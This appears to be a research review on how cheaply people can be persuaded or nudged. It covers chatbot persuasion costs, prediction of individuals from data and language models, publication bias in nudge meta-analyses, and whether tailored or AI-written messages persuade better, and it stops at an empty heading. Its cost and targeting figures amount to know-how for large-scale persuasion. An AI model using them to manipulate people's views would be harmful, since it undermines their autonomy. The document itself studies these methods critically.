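Reaching people with a message costs far more than monitoring them or predicting their behaviour. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that a campaign could persuade a voter for $48 to $74 with an AI chatbot, against about $100 with a video advertisement. In their experiments, some participants chatted with a bot that argued for a policy, such as letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition, and others watched a video arguing for the same policy. The two worked about equally well. In the experiment with a follow-up survey five weeks later, each had raised support for the tuition policy by about 5 percentage points. These experiments measured survey answers, so a "persuaded" voter may not vote differently.

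To measure the cost of recruiting people, the researchers then spent $199.74 on ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with a bot. They got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the model added 5 cents per conversation. If one conversation in twenty wins someone over, a persuaded voter costs about $74 (20 × $3.68). The figure fell to $53 when they paid people $1 to take part, and to $48 when they recruited on Prolific, a site where people answer surveys for money.

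A free model would have lowered the cost per persuaded voter only from $74 to $73, because nearly all the money went on getting people's attention. Few people took part even when offered payment. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 made at least two statements to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 of them. Recruiting through Prolific costs less, but it has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 persuaded voters.

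The $100 figure for the video assumes that only 1 percent of the effect measured in an experiment would survive outside it. People in an experiment pay more attention than people waiting for a YouTube video to start, so the researchers asked 12 academics and practitioners how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14 percent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 percent, for the video and left the chatbot's effect at its full size. Campaign practitioners put the price of a showing at about 5 cents. At that price, the median answer gives a cost of about $7 per persuaded voter for the video, which makes the chatbot seven to ten times as expensive as the video.

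A single chat costs at least $2.39 and a showing of the video costs 5 cents, so the chatbot is the cheaper way to persuade people only if its effect carries over to real life about 48 times as well as the video's. Some advantage is plausible, since a person typing replies is paying attention, but 48 times is a lot to assume. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and conclude that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing campaign methods.

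By their figures, a company whose assistant people already use every day could do it more cheaply, because it would not need to advertise for conversations. At 5 cents a conversation and one success in twenty, it would spend about $1 per persuaded voter, on the same generous assumption that the effect survives in full. It would also risk losing users who noticed the persuasion.

### How much the records reveal

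Cheap records are worth having only if they predict something. Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether detailed data can predict individual lives, the Fragile Families Challenge, and reported the results in 2020. They had nearly 13,000 variables on each of 4,242 American families, collected from a child's birth to the age of nine. They asked researchers to predict six outcomes at fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and 160 teams submitted predictions. The organisers scored them on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen, using a measure called R²:

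R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors ÷ the squared errors from guessing the average for everybody)

A model that does no better than guessing the average for everyone scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job. At a score of 0.2, the typical error was about 11 percent smaller than if everyone had been given the average, and at 0.05 it was about 2.5 percent smaller. A simple model with four variables, including the mother's education and marital status, did nearly as well as the best entries. Teams with very different methods also went wrong on the same families, which suggests that the records did not contain what mattered. An eviction may depend, for instance, on a landlord's decision to sell, which a survey of the child's early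 years would not show.

The teams had only about 2,000 families to learn from. Language models have since learned from far more text about people than any survey contains, and they are good at inferring personal details from what people write. Someone who complains about waiting to make a hook turn, for example, probably drives in Melbourne. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer attributes such as age, location and income. Its first guess agreed with human labellers 85 percent of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labelling. The test used attributes that the labellers could work out from the comments, so the 85 percent does not apply to people whose comments contain no such clues.

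Personality is harder to infer than an address. Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz (2024) had GPT-4 estimate people's personality scores from their social media posts, and the estimates correlated with their questionnaire results at about 0.29. That correlation accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in questionnaire scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the model would put someone on the correct side of the average about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

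Since 2024 researchers have also tried to build "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular person would. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The twins matched participants' answers to a standard social survey about 69 percent of the time. Participants matched their own answers about 81 percent of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the researchers reported the twins as 85 percent as accurate as the participants themselves. Models given only a person's age, sex, race and political leaning scored 71 percent on the same measure.

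Predictions were much less accurate in a larger test. In 2025 Olivier Toubia, Tianyi Peng and colleagues built digital twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions, then asked the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. On average, people's answers correlated with their twins' at only about 0.2. The detailed data helped somewhat in ranking people against one another, but did little to improve predictions of any particular person's exact answers.

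Much of the gap between the two results comes from the choice of measure. If 70 percent of people answer yes to a question, a model that always predicts yes will be right 70 percent of the time without using any information about individuals. Such a model would do poorly on a correlation, which measures how well the twin captures how its original differs from other people. An operator who wants to treat people differently needs to predict those differences. Stronger models have come out since both studies and may well do better, though no model can recover what the interview didn't cover.

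Daily routines are much easier to predict. Chaoming Song and colleagues (2010) studied three months of records from 50,000 mobile phone users. A guess that a person was in their usual place for that hour of the week was right about 70 percent of the time. The researchers calculated that a perfect algorithm could reach about 93 percent, and that this limit was similar for most people. High accuracy here may reveal little, because anyone can guess that a commuter is asleep at home at three in the morning. The Fitbit model in the exercise trial relied on the same kind of regularity in people's walking.

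Averages are easier to predict than individual behaviour, because individual errors cancel out. If each of 10,000 people has a 10 percent chance of buying a fridge this year, nobody can say who will buy one, but the total will almost certainly fall between 900 and 1,100. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's predictions for 70 American survey experiments correlated with the measured average effects at about 0.85, although GPT-4 tended to overstate the size of the effects. Forecasts like these can be very useful to an operator planning a campaign for a whole population, even if it knows little about any one person.

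Venkatasubramanian argues that prediction only ever puts a person in a class of people who behave a certain way on average, so a company that reports an accurate system does not necessarily know how a particular person will behave. This fits the work on life events, personality and survey answers. It fits routines less well, because a person's own past is the best guide to them, and the company has years of data on it. He adds that each inference about one person requires data about many others, so the demand for data keeps growing.

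### Predicting is not the same as knowing what works

Predicting who will act doesn't show whose behaviour a message would change. Hrnjic and Tomczak wrote in 2019 that prediction had become affordable enough that a personal laptop could train a simple model. But the model they wanted, which picks a nudge for each person, has to learn from records of who received which nudge and what they then did. Collecting more variables about each person doesn't replace those records, and Hrnjic and Tomczak warned that it doesn't automatically improve predictions either.

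For an operator that starts without users, running experiments on people costs far more than reading their messages. By the sample-size rule given earlier, showing that a nudge works 1.4 percentage points better on one half of the population than on the other takes about 92,000 people. Reading those people's messages for a year would cost about $10,000 at GPT-6 Luna's price. Recruiting them for an experiment would cost about $220,000 at $2.39 each, the lowest price at which Chen and colleagues got anyone into a conversation, and the experiment would test only one nudge and one way of dividing people up. Forecasts from a language model could help to choose which nudges to test, but those that Hewitt and colleagues checked were of average effects on survey answers. A platform with millions of users pays no recruitment fee, and its experiments are limited mainly by how much testing its users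 will tolerate.

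## How much do ordinary nudges change behaviour?

Even a system that predicts people well has to influence them through something like a reminder, a default or a rearranged page. Most of what researchers know about such nudges comes from hundreds of trials in which everyone in a group got the same one. Estimates of the average effect range from zero to *d* = 0.43.

### An average of 0.43, or of nothing

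A meta-analysis pools many studies into one weighted average, in which more precise studies count for more. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of nudges in January 2022, pooling 447 effects from 212 publications. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, that puts the average nudged person ahead of about 67 percent of people who weren't nudged.

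Mertens and colleagues also found that small studies reported bigger effects than large ones, a common sign of publication bias. They calculated that the true average would be 0.31 if the bias was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe. They judged it moderate and kept 0.43 as their headline estimate.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, one of two replies that appeared in the same journal that July. Their method applies many corrections for publication bias. Some estimate how much less likely a trial is to be published when its result isn't statistically significant. Others plot each effect against its imprecision and fit a line to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. The method then averages the results, giving more weight to the corrections that predict the data best.

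| Type of nudge | Uncorrected *d* | Corrected | Corrected, using only the most precise result from each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Structure (defaults, order, effort) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Information (labels, facts, what others do) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance (reminders, commitments) | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The title of Maier and colleagues' paper, "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias", is stronger than their results justify. They report a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an average effect of zero with how well they fit some other average. For all nudges together it was 0.95, close to the neutral value of 1. When they used only the most precise results, it favoured a real effect by about three to one. For information nudges it favoured zero by 34 to one. So they had good evidence that labels and messages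 do very little on average, but couldn't tell whether changes to the structure of a choice have an effect.

In the other reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three different corrections and got average effects of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They emphasised the spread more than the average. Under the severe correction, which gave 0.08, 95 percent of the true effects would lie between −0.92 and 1.08. Some nudges would backfire badly and others would work better than almost anything else in social science, though part of that spread may come from publication bias.

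In *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a September 2026 post on his blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objects to corrections for publication bias that put the average effect of nudges near zero. These corrections assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so an average near zero means that almost half of all nudges have negative effects. Yet about 91 percent of published estimates are positive, which on this assumption implies that researchers found many negative effects and never published them. Schimmack points out that the same data would arise if nudges seldom backfire, most have almost no effect and a few have large effects. The published results alone can't show which explanation is right.

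He then averaged only the positive half of each fitted curve and got 0.26 with Maier and colleagues' method and 0.44 with one of the methods that Szaszi and colleagues used. These averages don't justify using the original 0.43 as a forecast, because any wide bell curve centred on zero has a positive half with a sizeable average, and someone about to launch a nudge doesn't know which half it will fall in. But the averages are relevant to an operator that can test twenty nudges and keep the best three.

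Others doubt that the average means anything. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, looked up the studies behind the most extreme results. The largest effect on food choice, 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions of pasta on some days, and customers ate more. Barbara Rolls, who ran that study, told them that it involved no nudge at all. The largest effect of a reminder came from a trial that texted teenagers about bedtime. The texts had no significant effect on the 46 participants as a whole, but the meta-analysis included only the result for the 20 who were white and not Hispanic, which was 1.18. (The original researchers hadn't reported the rest separately and didn't answer a request for the figures.)

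### The trouble with small studies

Later syntheses are larger but have the same problem. In 2025, Hu, Xia and colleagues combined 14 meta-analyses of nudges, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review of research on self-regulation, reports that their average effect was 0.27. It was 0.29 when they averaged across models of publication bias, but 0.004 when they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects.

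Whether nudges work on average depends a good deal on why small studies report larger effects. Selective publication is one reason. Small studies may also change behaviour more, because a researcher who talks to 80 people in a canteen can influence each of them more than a city can by sending 80,000 letters. If so, correcting for publication bias by extrapolating to a perfectly precise study removes real effects along with false ones.

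*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 144 estimates of how far information, appeals, social comparison and nudges get households to save energy, recycle or drive less. *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action* (Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues, 2019) had collected the data and found an average benefit of 0.093. Using the same family of methods as Maier and colleagues, Hardaker and colleagues got exactly zero, with odds of 63 to one in favour of no average effect. That result depended heavily on one correction for publication bias, which extrapolates from small studies to precise ones and received nearly all the weight. Without corrections of that kind, the average was 0.064 and the evidence favoured neither an average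 effect nor its absence.

Their breakdown also suggests that volunteers may respond more. Before any correction, the average benefit was 0.278 in trials whose participants had chosen to take part and 0.040 in trials on people who hadn't. For the 11 estimates that Nisa and colleagues had classed as nudges in a narrow sense, separate from information and comparison, the benefit fell from 0.352 to 0.169 after correction, with too few estimates to rule out zero.

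Messages about what other people do had a small average benefit across the 89 studies of health behaviour in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025), but it disappeared after correction. The broadest synthesis, *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable. It pooled 269 meta-analyses covering 6,327 randomised trials. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, with zero well outside the range of uncertainty. But the trials tested incentives and training in how to make decisions as well as nudges, so 0.063 is not an estimate for nudges alone.

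### Every trial that two nudge units ran

Between 2015 and July 2019, two nudge units in the United States ran 165 trials. They recorded and wrote a report on every one, so nobody has to guess about unreported trials. The Office of Evaluation Sciences works with federal agencies, and the North American office of Britain's Behavioural Insights Team worked mostly with cities.

DellaVigna and Linos analysed 126 trials that assigned people at random, had a clear control group, paid no incentives and measured a yes-or-no outcome. These trials tested 243 nudges on 23.5 million people. Typical nudges included a simpler email to service members about re-enrolling in a savings plan and a postcard asking homeowners to make repairs required by the city's code. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by 1.4 percentage points from a base of 17.2 percent, a relative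 increase of 8 percent. Some nudges failed, including a redesigned web page that was meant to attract applicants to a city board but put them off instead.

For comparison, DellaVigna and Linos applied the same selection rules to nudge trials from academic journals. That left 26 papers, covering 74 nudges and about 505,000 participants. The average gain was 8.7 percentage points, from a base of 26 percent.

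In the published version of their study (2022), DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. The best result narrowly cleared the usual threshold for statistical significance in nine of the 26 papers and narrowly missed it in only two. They estimated that a trial with no significant result had about a one in ten chance of being published. Small samples made this worse. Journal trials that could reliably detect only effects of 6 points or more reported an average gain of about 6.4 points, while those that could detect an effect of 1 point reported about 1.2. Sample size made little difference among the nudge units' trials. The nudges also differed, as academics had more often spoken to people face to face or redesigned the options in front of them, while the units mostly sent letters and emails.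 The units told the researchers that constraints from their agencies had left their designs far from what they wanted.

Part of the 8.7 points is a mistake. A companion post on Data Colada, the blog by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, re-examines a trial in school cafeterias. Some schools got nudges such as attractive fruit bowls, some got a professional chef who changed the food, some got both and some got neither. The valid comparison put the effect of the nudges at 3 percent. DellaVigna and Linos also counted the 27 percent difference between schools with both and schools with neither, which includes the effect of the chef.

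Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nudges*, offer a further explanation for the gap between academic and government trials, based on 123 trials, many of them the same ones. Academics more often stopped measuring results within a week, and more often counted only one way of taking the action, such as getting vaccinated at a single clinic. They also tended to study people who were already more likely to act. The share of the control group that acted without a nudge was 14 percentage points higher in academic trials. Adjusting for these differences cut the gap from 5.7 percentage points to 3.0. Publication bias still mattered, but some academic trials had also measured outcomes that were easier to change.

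The nudge units' result also helps with the dispute over averages. For a yes-or-no outcome at 17.2 percent, the standard deviation is about 38 points, so a gain of 1.4 points is a *d* of about 0.04. Maier and colleagues published the same figure in a paper whose title begins "No evidence". The two nudge units detected an effect of this size by testing millions of people, but few academic trials are large enough to do so. A *d* of 0.43 would mean a gain of about 16 points, which hardly any government letter achieves.

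DellaVigna and Linos asked academics and practitioners to forecast the nudge units' average effect, which was 1.4 percentage points. The median forecast was 4 points, though people who ran nudges for a living guessed 1.95. DellaVigna and Linos regard 1.4 as a lower bound on what behavioural science can do, partly because an agency that tests several versions can adopt the best one, and partly because the units could almost never change a default.

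### Why defaults do better

A default is what happens to a person who does nothing. A reminder works only on people who read it and act, whereas a default also affects people who do neither. Suppose that 25 percent of employees want to join a savings plan enough to fill in a form, 15 percent want to stay out, and 60 percent never get round to deciding. If joining requires a form, 25 percent join. A reminder that prompts one in twenty of the undecided to join raises this to 28 percent. If the company instead enrols everyone and lets them leave, the 15 percent who want to stay out leave and 85 percent remain.

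Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled studies of defaults in 2019 and found an average *d* of 0.68, with wide variation. Inertia is only part of the explanation, because defaults had larger effects when people took them as a recommendation, or felt that they already owned the default option and would lose something by giving it up. Maier and colleagues' corrected estimates for nudges that alter structure are much lower, at 0.12 to 0.23, but they combine defaults with changes to portion sizes and menu order. Szaszi and colleagues are sceptical about nudges in general but make an exception for defaults.

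Defaults fail when someone still has to act. A clinic can book everyone a flu vaccination unless they cancel, but a patient who does nothing doesn't get vaccinated, so DellaVigna and Linos didn't count such bookings as defaults. Similarly, presuming consent to organ donation treats far more people as willing donors, but when Adam Arshad and colleagues compared 35 countries in 2019, those that presumed consent did not have significantly more deceased donors. Families still have a say, and hospitals need staff and beds to carry out donations.

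The effect of defaults also shrinks over time. James Choi and colleagues followed nine American workplace pension plans in *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024). Automatic enrolment gets many more people into a plan at the start, but they calculated that in the long run it raises saving by only about 0.6 percent of income. Workers change jobs and withdraw the money, and many of those who stay opt out when the plan is due to raise their contributions automatically. A low default rate can even reduce some workers' saving, because they would have chosen a higher rate themselves.

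A government usually needs a new rule, and sometimes a new law, to change a default, while a company that runs an app can change one for all its users in an afternoon. Trials by public agencies therefore provide little evidence about defaults, the nudge that private operators can use most easily.

### What fades, and what only moves

Most trials end soon after the nudge. Mehic (2026), in *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?*, analysed later effects across 42 publications on environmental nudges, with about 614,000 participants. The average effect was 0.30, without the kind of correction that shrank the other averages. Effects declined with time but remained statistically significant up to 60 days after the nudge. After that, the results varied more and more.

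The effect of a nudge fades more slowly when the nudge is repeated. Some American energy companies post reports to their customers that compare each household's electricity use with its neighbours'. Hunt Allcott and Todd Rogers found in 2014 that when the reports stopped after about two years, the savings shrank by 10 to 20 percent a year. At 15 percent a year, a household that had been saving 2 percent would still save about 1.2 percent three years later. The savings probably lasted because households had formed habits or bought better appliances.

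Savings also shrank as the programme spread. In 2015 Allcott found that results from the first ten sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101. Companies with environmentally minded customers had signed up first.

Saccardo and colleagues ran two trials of text reminders about Covid-19 vaccination with UCLA Health, a large Californian healthcare provider, in early 2021, and found that the effect depended heavily on patients' existing motivation. Patients who had recently had a flu jab responded more than those who hadn't. Patients in counties that had voted Republican in 2020 responded little or not at all. The first reminder raised vaccinations at UCLA Health by 2.8 percentage points, and a second, sent to people who had not responded to the first, raised them by 0.8.

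Across the 123 trials, effects grew as the share of people who would have acted anyway rose to about 30 percent, and shrank above that, presumably because fewer people remained to persuade. The New York students who nearly renewed their aid applications without help fit this pattern. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites similar research showing that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option, not on whether anyone disclosed the nudge.

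The vaccine trial also shows how a nudge can seem to create behaviour that it has only moved. The reminder linked to UCLA Health's booking page, but patients could get the vaccine elsewhere, and Saccardo and colleagues had the state's records as well as the provider's:

| Vaccinations counted | Without the reminder | Gain from the first reminder |
|---|---|---|
| At UCLA Health, within four weeks | 10.6% | 2.8 points |
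| At UCLA Health, within eight weeks | 13.4% | 2.8 points |
| Anywhere in California, within four weeks | 30.2% | 1.0 point |
| Anywhere in California, within eight weeks | 38.8% | 0.5 points (may be chance) |

Almost two thirds of the four-week gain at UCLA Health came from people who would otherwise have gone to a pharmacy or another clinic within the same four weeks. Some of the others would have been vaccinated a month later. Earlier vaccination matters a lot in a pandemic, so the reminder did some good. But a researcher with only the provider's records would have reported an effect nearly six times as large as the one in the state's records at eight weeks.

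For a commercial operator, the 2.8 points may be the figure that matters most. A shop that draws a customer away from a rival has made a sale, even if the customer would otherwise have bought the same fridge from the rival. The gain at UCLA Health was also just as large after eight weeks as after four. Nudges that do little to change what people do in total can still be worth paying for, because they can change where people spend their money.

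### From 1.4 points to a country

Suppose a government emails 100 million adults about something that 17.2 percent of them would do anyway. If the email has the nudge units' average effect, 18.6 million people act, 1.4 million more than without it. An email costs almost nothing. Even letters at a dollar each would cost about $71 for every extra person who acts, which is a good price for a pension contribution or a paid fine. A company that earns $20 from each extra customer would make $28 million from one message with the same effect.

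The email raises a recipient's chance of acting only from 17.2 to 18.6 percent. About 12 in 13 of those who act would have done so without it. At that rate, someone who received ten such nudges a year, each on a different matter, would make one different decision about every seven years. This estimate doesn't apply to an app that prompts its users twenty times a day, because repeated prompts on the same matter tend to have less effect, as happened with the second vaccine reminder. It also doesn't cover defaults.

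An average gain of 1.4 points can also hide much larger effects on some people. The average includes people who never saw the message, so if 40 percent of recipients opened the email, the gain among them was 3.5 points. Or perhaps, out of 100 million recipients, 14 million became 10 points more likely to act and the rest didn't react. If a trial reports only the average, readers can't tell which of these happened, though knowing who the 14 million are would be very valuable to an operator.

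## Does tailoring a nudge to the person make it stronger?

Tailoring means using data about a person to choose which nudge or message to send them. The best-known evidence that it works is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which reported that advertisements matched to people's personalities brought up to 50 percent more purchases than unmatched ones.

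### Ads for introverts

Facebook didn't let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers used Likes, the pages and interests that users had endorsed. They had a database of millions of people who had shared their Likes and taken a personality test. In it, liking "Making People Laugh" went with extraversion and liking "Stargate" with introversion. The researchers wrote ads for a British beauty retailer in two styles, one for each type, and ran both styles on both audiences. In seven days the campaign reached 3.1 million users and produced 390 purchases:

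| Purchases per 100,000 people reached | Introvert-style ad | Extravert-style ad |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted audience | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverted audience | 11.4 | 14.4 |

People who saw the matching ad were 1.54 times as likely to buy as people who saw the mismatched one, but no more likely to click. The retailer gained about one extra sale for every 19,000 people shown the matching ad instead.

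But a retailer that knows nothing about its customers would send everyone its best ad, rather than sending each person the wrong one. If the whole audience had seen the introvert-style ad, about 13.6 in 100,000 would have bought, compared with 15.1 with perfect matching. The gain from tailoring is then about 11 percent, which could be due to chance because there were so few purchases.

A second campaign, for a crossword app, matched ads to how much people like novelty. The ad written for conventional people did better with them than the ad written for adventurous people, and it did no worse with the adventurous audience. So sending the conventional ad to everybody would have worked at least as well as tailoring.

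Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that these campaigns were not properly randomised. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software then selects which members see each ad, favouring those likely to respond. The crossword ad for adventurous people reached 29,277 people in one audience and 8,926 in the other. Part of the difference in sales may therefore come from who saw each ad rather than from its content. *The A-B Test Deception*, a seminar abstract on online advertising, describes the same flaw in the testing tools that platforms offer advertisers. The campaigns may also have understated the effect of tailoring, because Matz and colleagues targeted people using a single Like each, and a fuller profile might have worked better.

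### Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, four months after that paper appeared, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The data came from a personality quiz that about 300,000 people had installed and that also collected their friends' information. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million users were affected. The firm, which closed later that year, had been run by Alexander Nix, who advertised its success at influencing voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities, as Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky recount in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*.

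What Cambridge Analytica achieved is much less clear. Simchon and colleagues list Britain's Vote Leave among the campaigns it worked on, but the country's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the firm had taken no part in the referendum beyond some early enquiries. The regulator also found that the firm's methods were mostly standard and that some of its own staff doubted their accuracy. The scandal is good evidence that a company could take personal data on a huge scale, but nobody has published a randomised trial of the firm's messages, so we can learn little from it about whether they changed votes.

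### What targeted advertising adds

There is much better evidence on ordinary targeted advertising, because Facebook can withhold a campaign from a random group of users and compare their purchases with those of other users. Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer analysed more than 600 such experiments in 2023. The median campaign raised early steps, such as visits to a web page, by 29 percent, but purchases and similar final steps by only 5 percent. These campaigns already used the platform's data and software.

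Meta normally learns from advertisers' own sites who bought something, and uses this to find similar people. In an experiment across tens of thousands of advertisers, Nils Wernerfelt, Anna Tuchman and colleagues (2022) had Meta deliver some ads without that information. They estimated that this raised the median cost of winning one extra customer from about $44 to $60, or 37 percent.

That is a serious loss for a small business. But it does not show that data make an ad more persuasive, because both conditions used the same ads and differed only in who saw them. The gain came from finding people whom the ad would influence, a skill that Doctorow concedes technology companies have.

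### Apps that choose the moment

Health apps can tailor nudges more closely because they can adjust both the message and its timing. In a 2019 study, Predrag Klasnja, Susan Murphy and colleagues tested an app called HeartSteps on 44 adults for six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app randomly sent or withheld a suggestion suited to the person's circumstances, such as the weather and the time of day. This let the researchers compare each person's steps over the next half hour with and without a suggestion.

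On average, a suggestion increased step counts by 14 percent, or about 35 steps. Suggestions to take a walk produced the gain, while prompts to stand up and move about had no detectable effect. The increase was 66 percent on the first day, but the fitted trend fell to zero after about four weeks, even though the messages suited the moment.

Google's Fitbit trial compared several ways of choosing a message. In the first month, people whose nudges were chosen by a learning algorithm took about 300 more steps a day than people who got no nudges, 218 more than people who got random ones, and 238 more than people whose nudges were chosen by a fixed rule, based on a survey of what kept them from exercising. Random nudges therefore added about 80 steps a day and survey-based nudges about 60, so matching messages to people's survey answers worked no better than choosing them at random.

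The algorithm did better because it learned from how people responded, but some of its advantage may not have come from tailoring. An algorithm with no information about individual users could also have found that messages about people's ability to exercise worked well. To isolate the effect of tailoring, the trial would have needed a group that received the best single message every day.

The wider literature is more favourable to tailoring. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) summarises research in which tailored health messages and websites changed behaviour more than untailored ones, though the effects varied by population, behaviour and method of tailoring. Publication bias may have inflated these results, as it did the average effect reported for nudges.

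### When a language model writes the message

A language model can write a separate message for each type of person for almost nothing, a job that used to take a copywriter. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported four studies with 1,788 participants, in which messages that ChatGPT wrote to fit people's personality, politics or moral outlook had more influence than messages that did not fit. Telling people that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities did not detectably change the advantage of the matched messages.

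Political scientists looked for the same advantage and mostly failed to find it. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 facts about each reader and found that its tailored messages did not change opinions significantly more than its general ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested messages on immigration and on teachers' politics. Every version moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The tailored message was not clearly better than the general one, though the study could detect a 2-point difference.

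The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which nearly 77,000 British participants talked with AI models that tried to change their views on political issues. The study tried three ways of tailoring: giving the model the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it, training the model on conversations labelled with such data, and training a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. Taken together, these methods added 0.43 points, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64, to conversations that moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. No single method added more than 1 point. Instructing the model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive, about five times as much as tailoring.

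### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers comparing tailored messages with different alternatives. In the first experiment by Matz and colleagues in 2024, 120 people saw pairs of iPhone ads, one written for outgoing people and one for quiet people, and marked which they found more effective. Extraverts leaned towards the extravert's ad. This shows that a language model can write for a personality type, but, as in the Facebook campaigns, the experiment compared the matching ad with one for the opposite type rather than an untailored one.

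Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people charity posts that fitted their age, sex, politics and religiosity, posts that fitted somebody quite different, and general posts. Participants could give away part of a ten-cent bonus. Compared with general posts, matched posts did better in one experiment and mismatched posts did worse in the other. Comparing matched posts only with mismatched ones would have counted the harm from mismatching as a benefit of tailoring.

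Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) describe a similar case from political persuasion in *Personalized to Persuade*. Lin and colleagues ran three experiments in which every chatbot tailored its answers, and afterwards identified personalisation as the most effective technique. They then ran a fourth experiment that included a group given untailored answers, and found no significant difference between that group and the one given tailored answers.

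A widely cited result has also weakened. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 won more agreement in debates when it had personal information about its opponent. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) after finding a calculation error. Their best estimate is still a 49 percent advantage, but the margin of error runs from a 3 percent disadvantage to a 128 percent advantage. Their finding that GPT-4 with personal information beat human debaters stands, though this may be due more to GPT-4 itself than to the information.

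The studies also measure different things. In experiments on personality, participants often rate how persuasive a message seems. Simchon and colleagues found that people rated political ads matched to their personality as more persuasive, and *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) reports that a warning didn't remove that advantage. But *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) notes that people can like a message more without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and displayed personality changed how much people trusted it, but didn't consistently change how much they gave to charity.

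Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue instead that the political studies used the wrong data. They say that age, sex and party are crude, and that a message should fit a person's values and personality. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that these crude facts strongly shape political opinions and are what campaigns have. They agreed that richer data might work better and that their own result did not rule this out.

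Several later studies used richer data but did not produce the gains that Teeny and Matz would predict. The British experiments included people's own explanations of their views, which reveal more about the reader's thinking than a personality score does. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) went further. They had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One version had their answers to a survey that typically took 26 minutes, one had access to earlier conversations, and one had no information about them.

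People rated the informed versions as much more personal, but did not feel closer to them and were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from them. After the first conversation, they were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people who had talked to the uninformed version (*d* of about −0.4), although the gap later narrowed for the survey version. The instructions to be personal, rather than the data, may have put people off, since the version with a memory had nothing stored on the first day and still did worse. The study measured willingness to take advice in general, not persuasion towards a fixed goal, so a chatbot designed to sell something might make better use of the survey.

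Yazan and colleagues told 407 people about an invented city's flood barrier and the budget that experts recommended for its risks, then gave a chatbot the goal of arguing against the experts. Every version of the chatbot made the same arguments, but one announced that it would explain them through the participant's own work or hobbies. The plain version, neither tailored nor warm, changed people's confidence most. With every version, most people who had first approved the budget went on to reject it.

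### Why a general message is hard to beat

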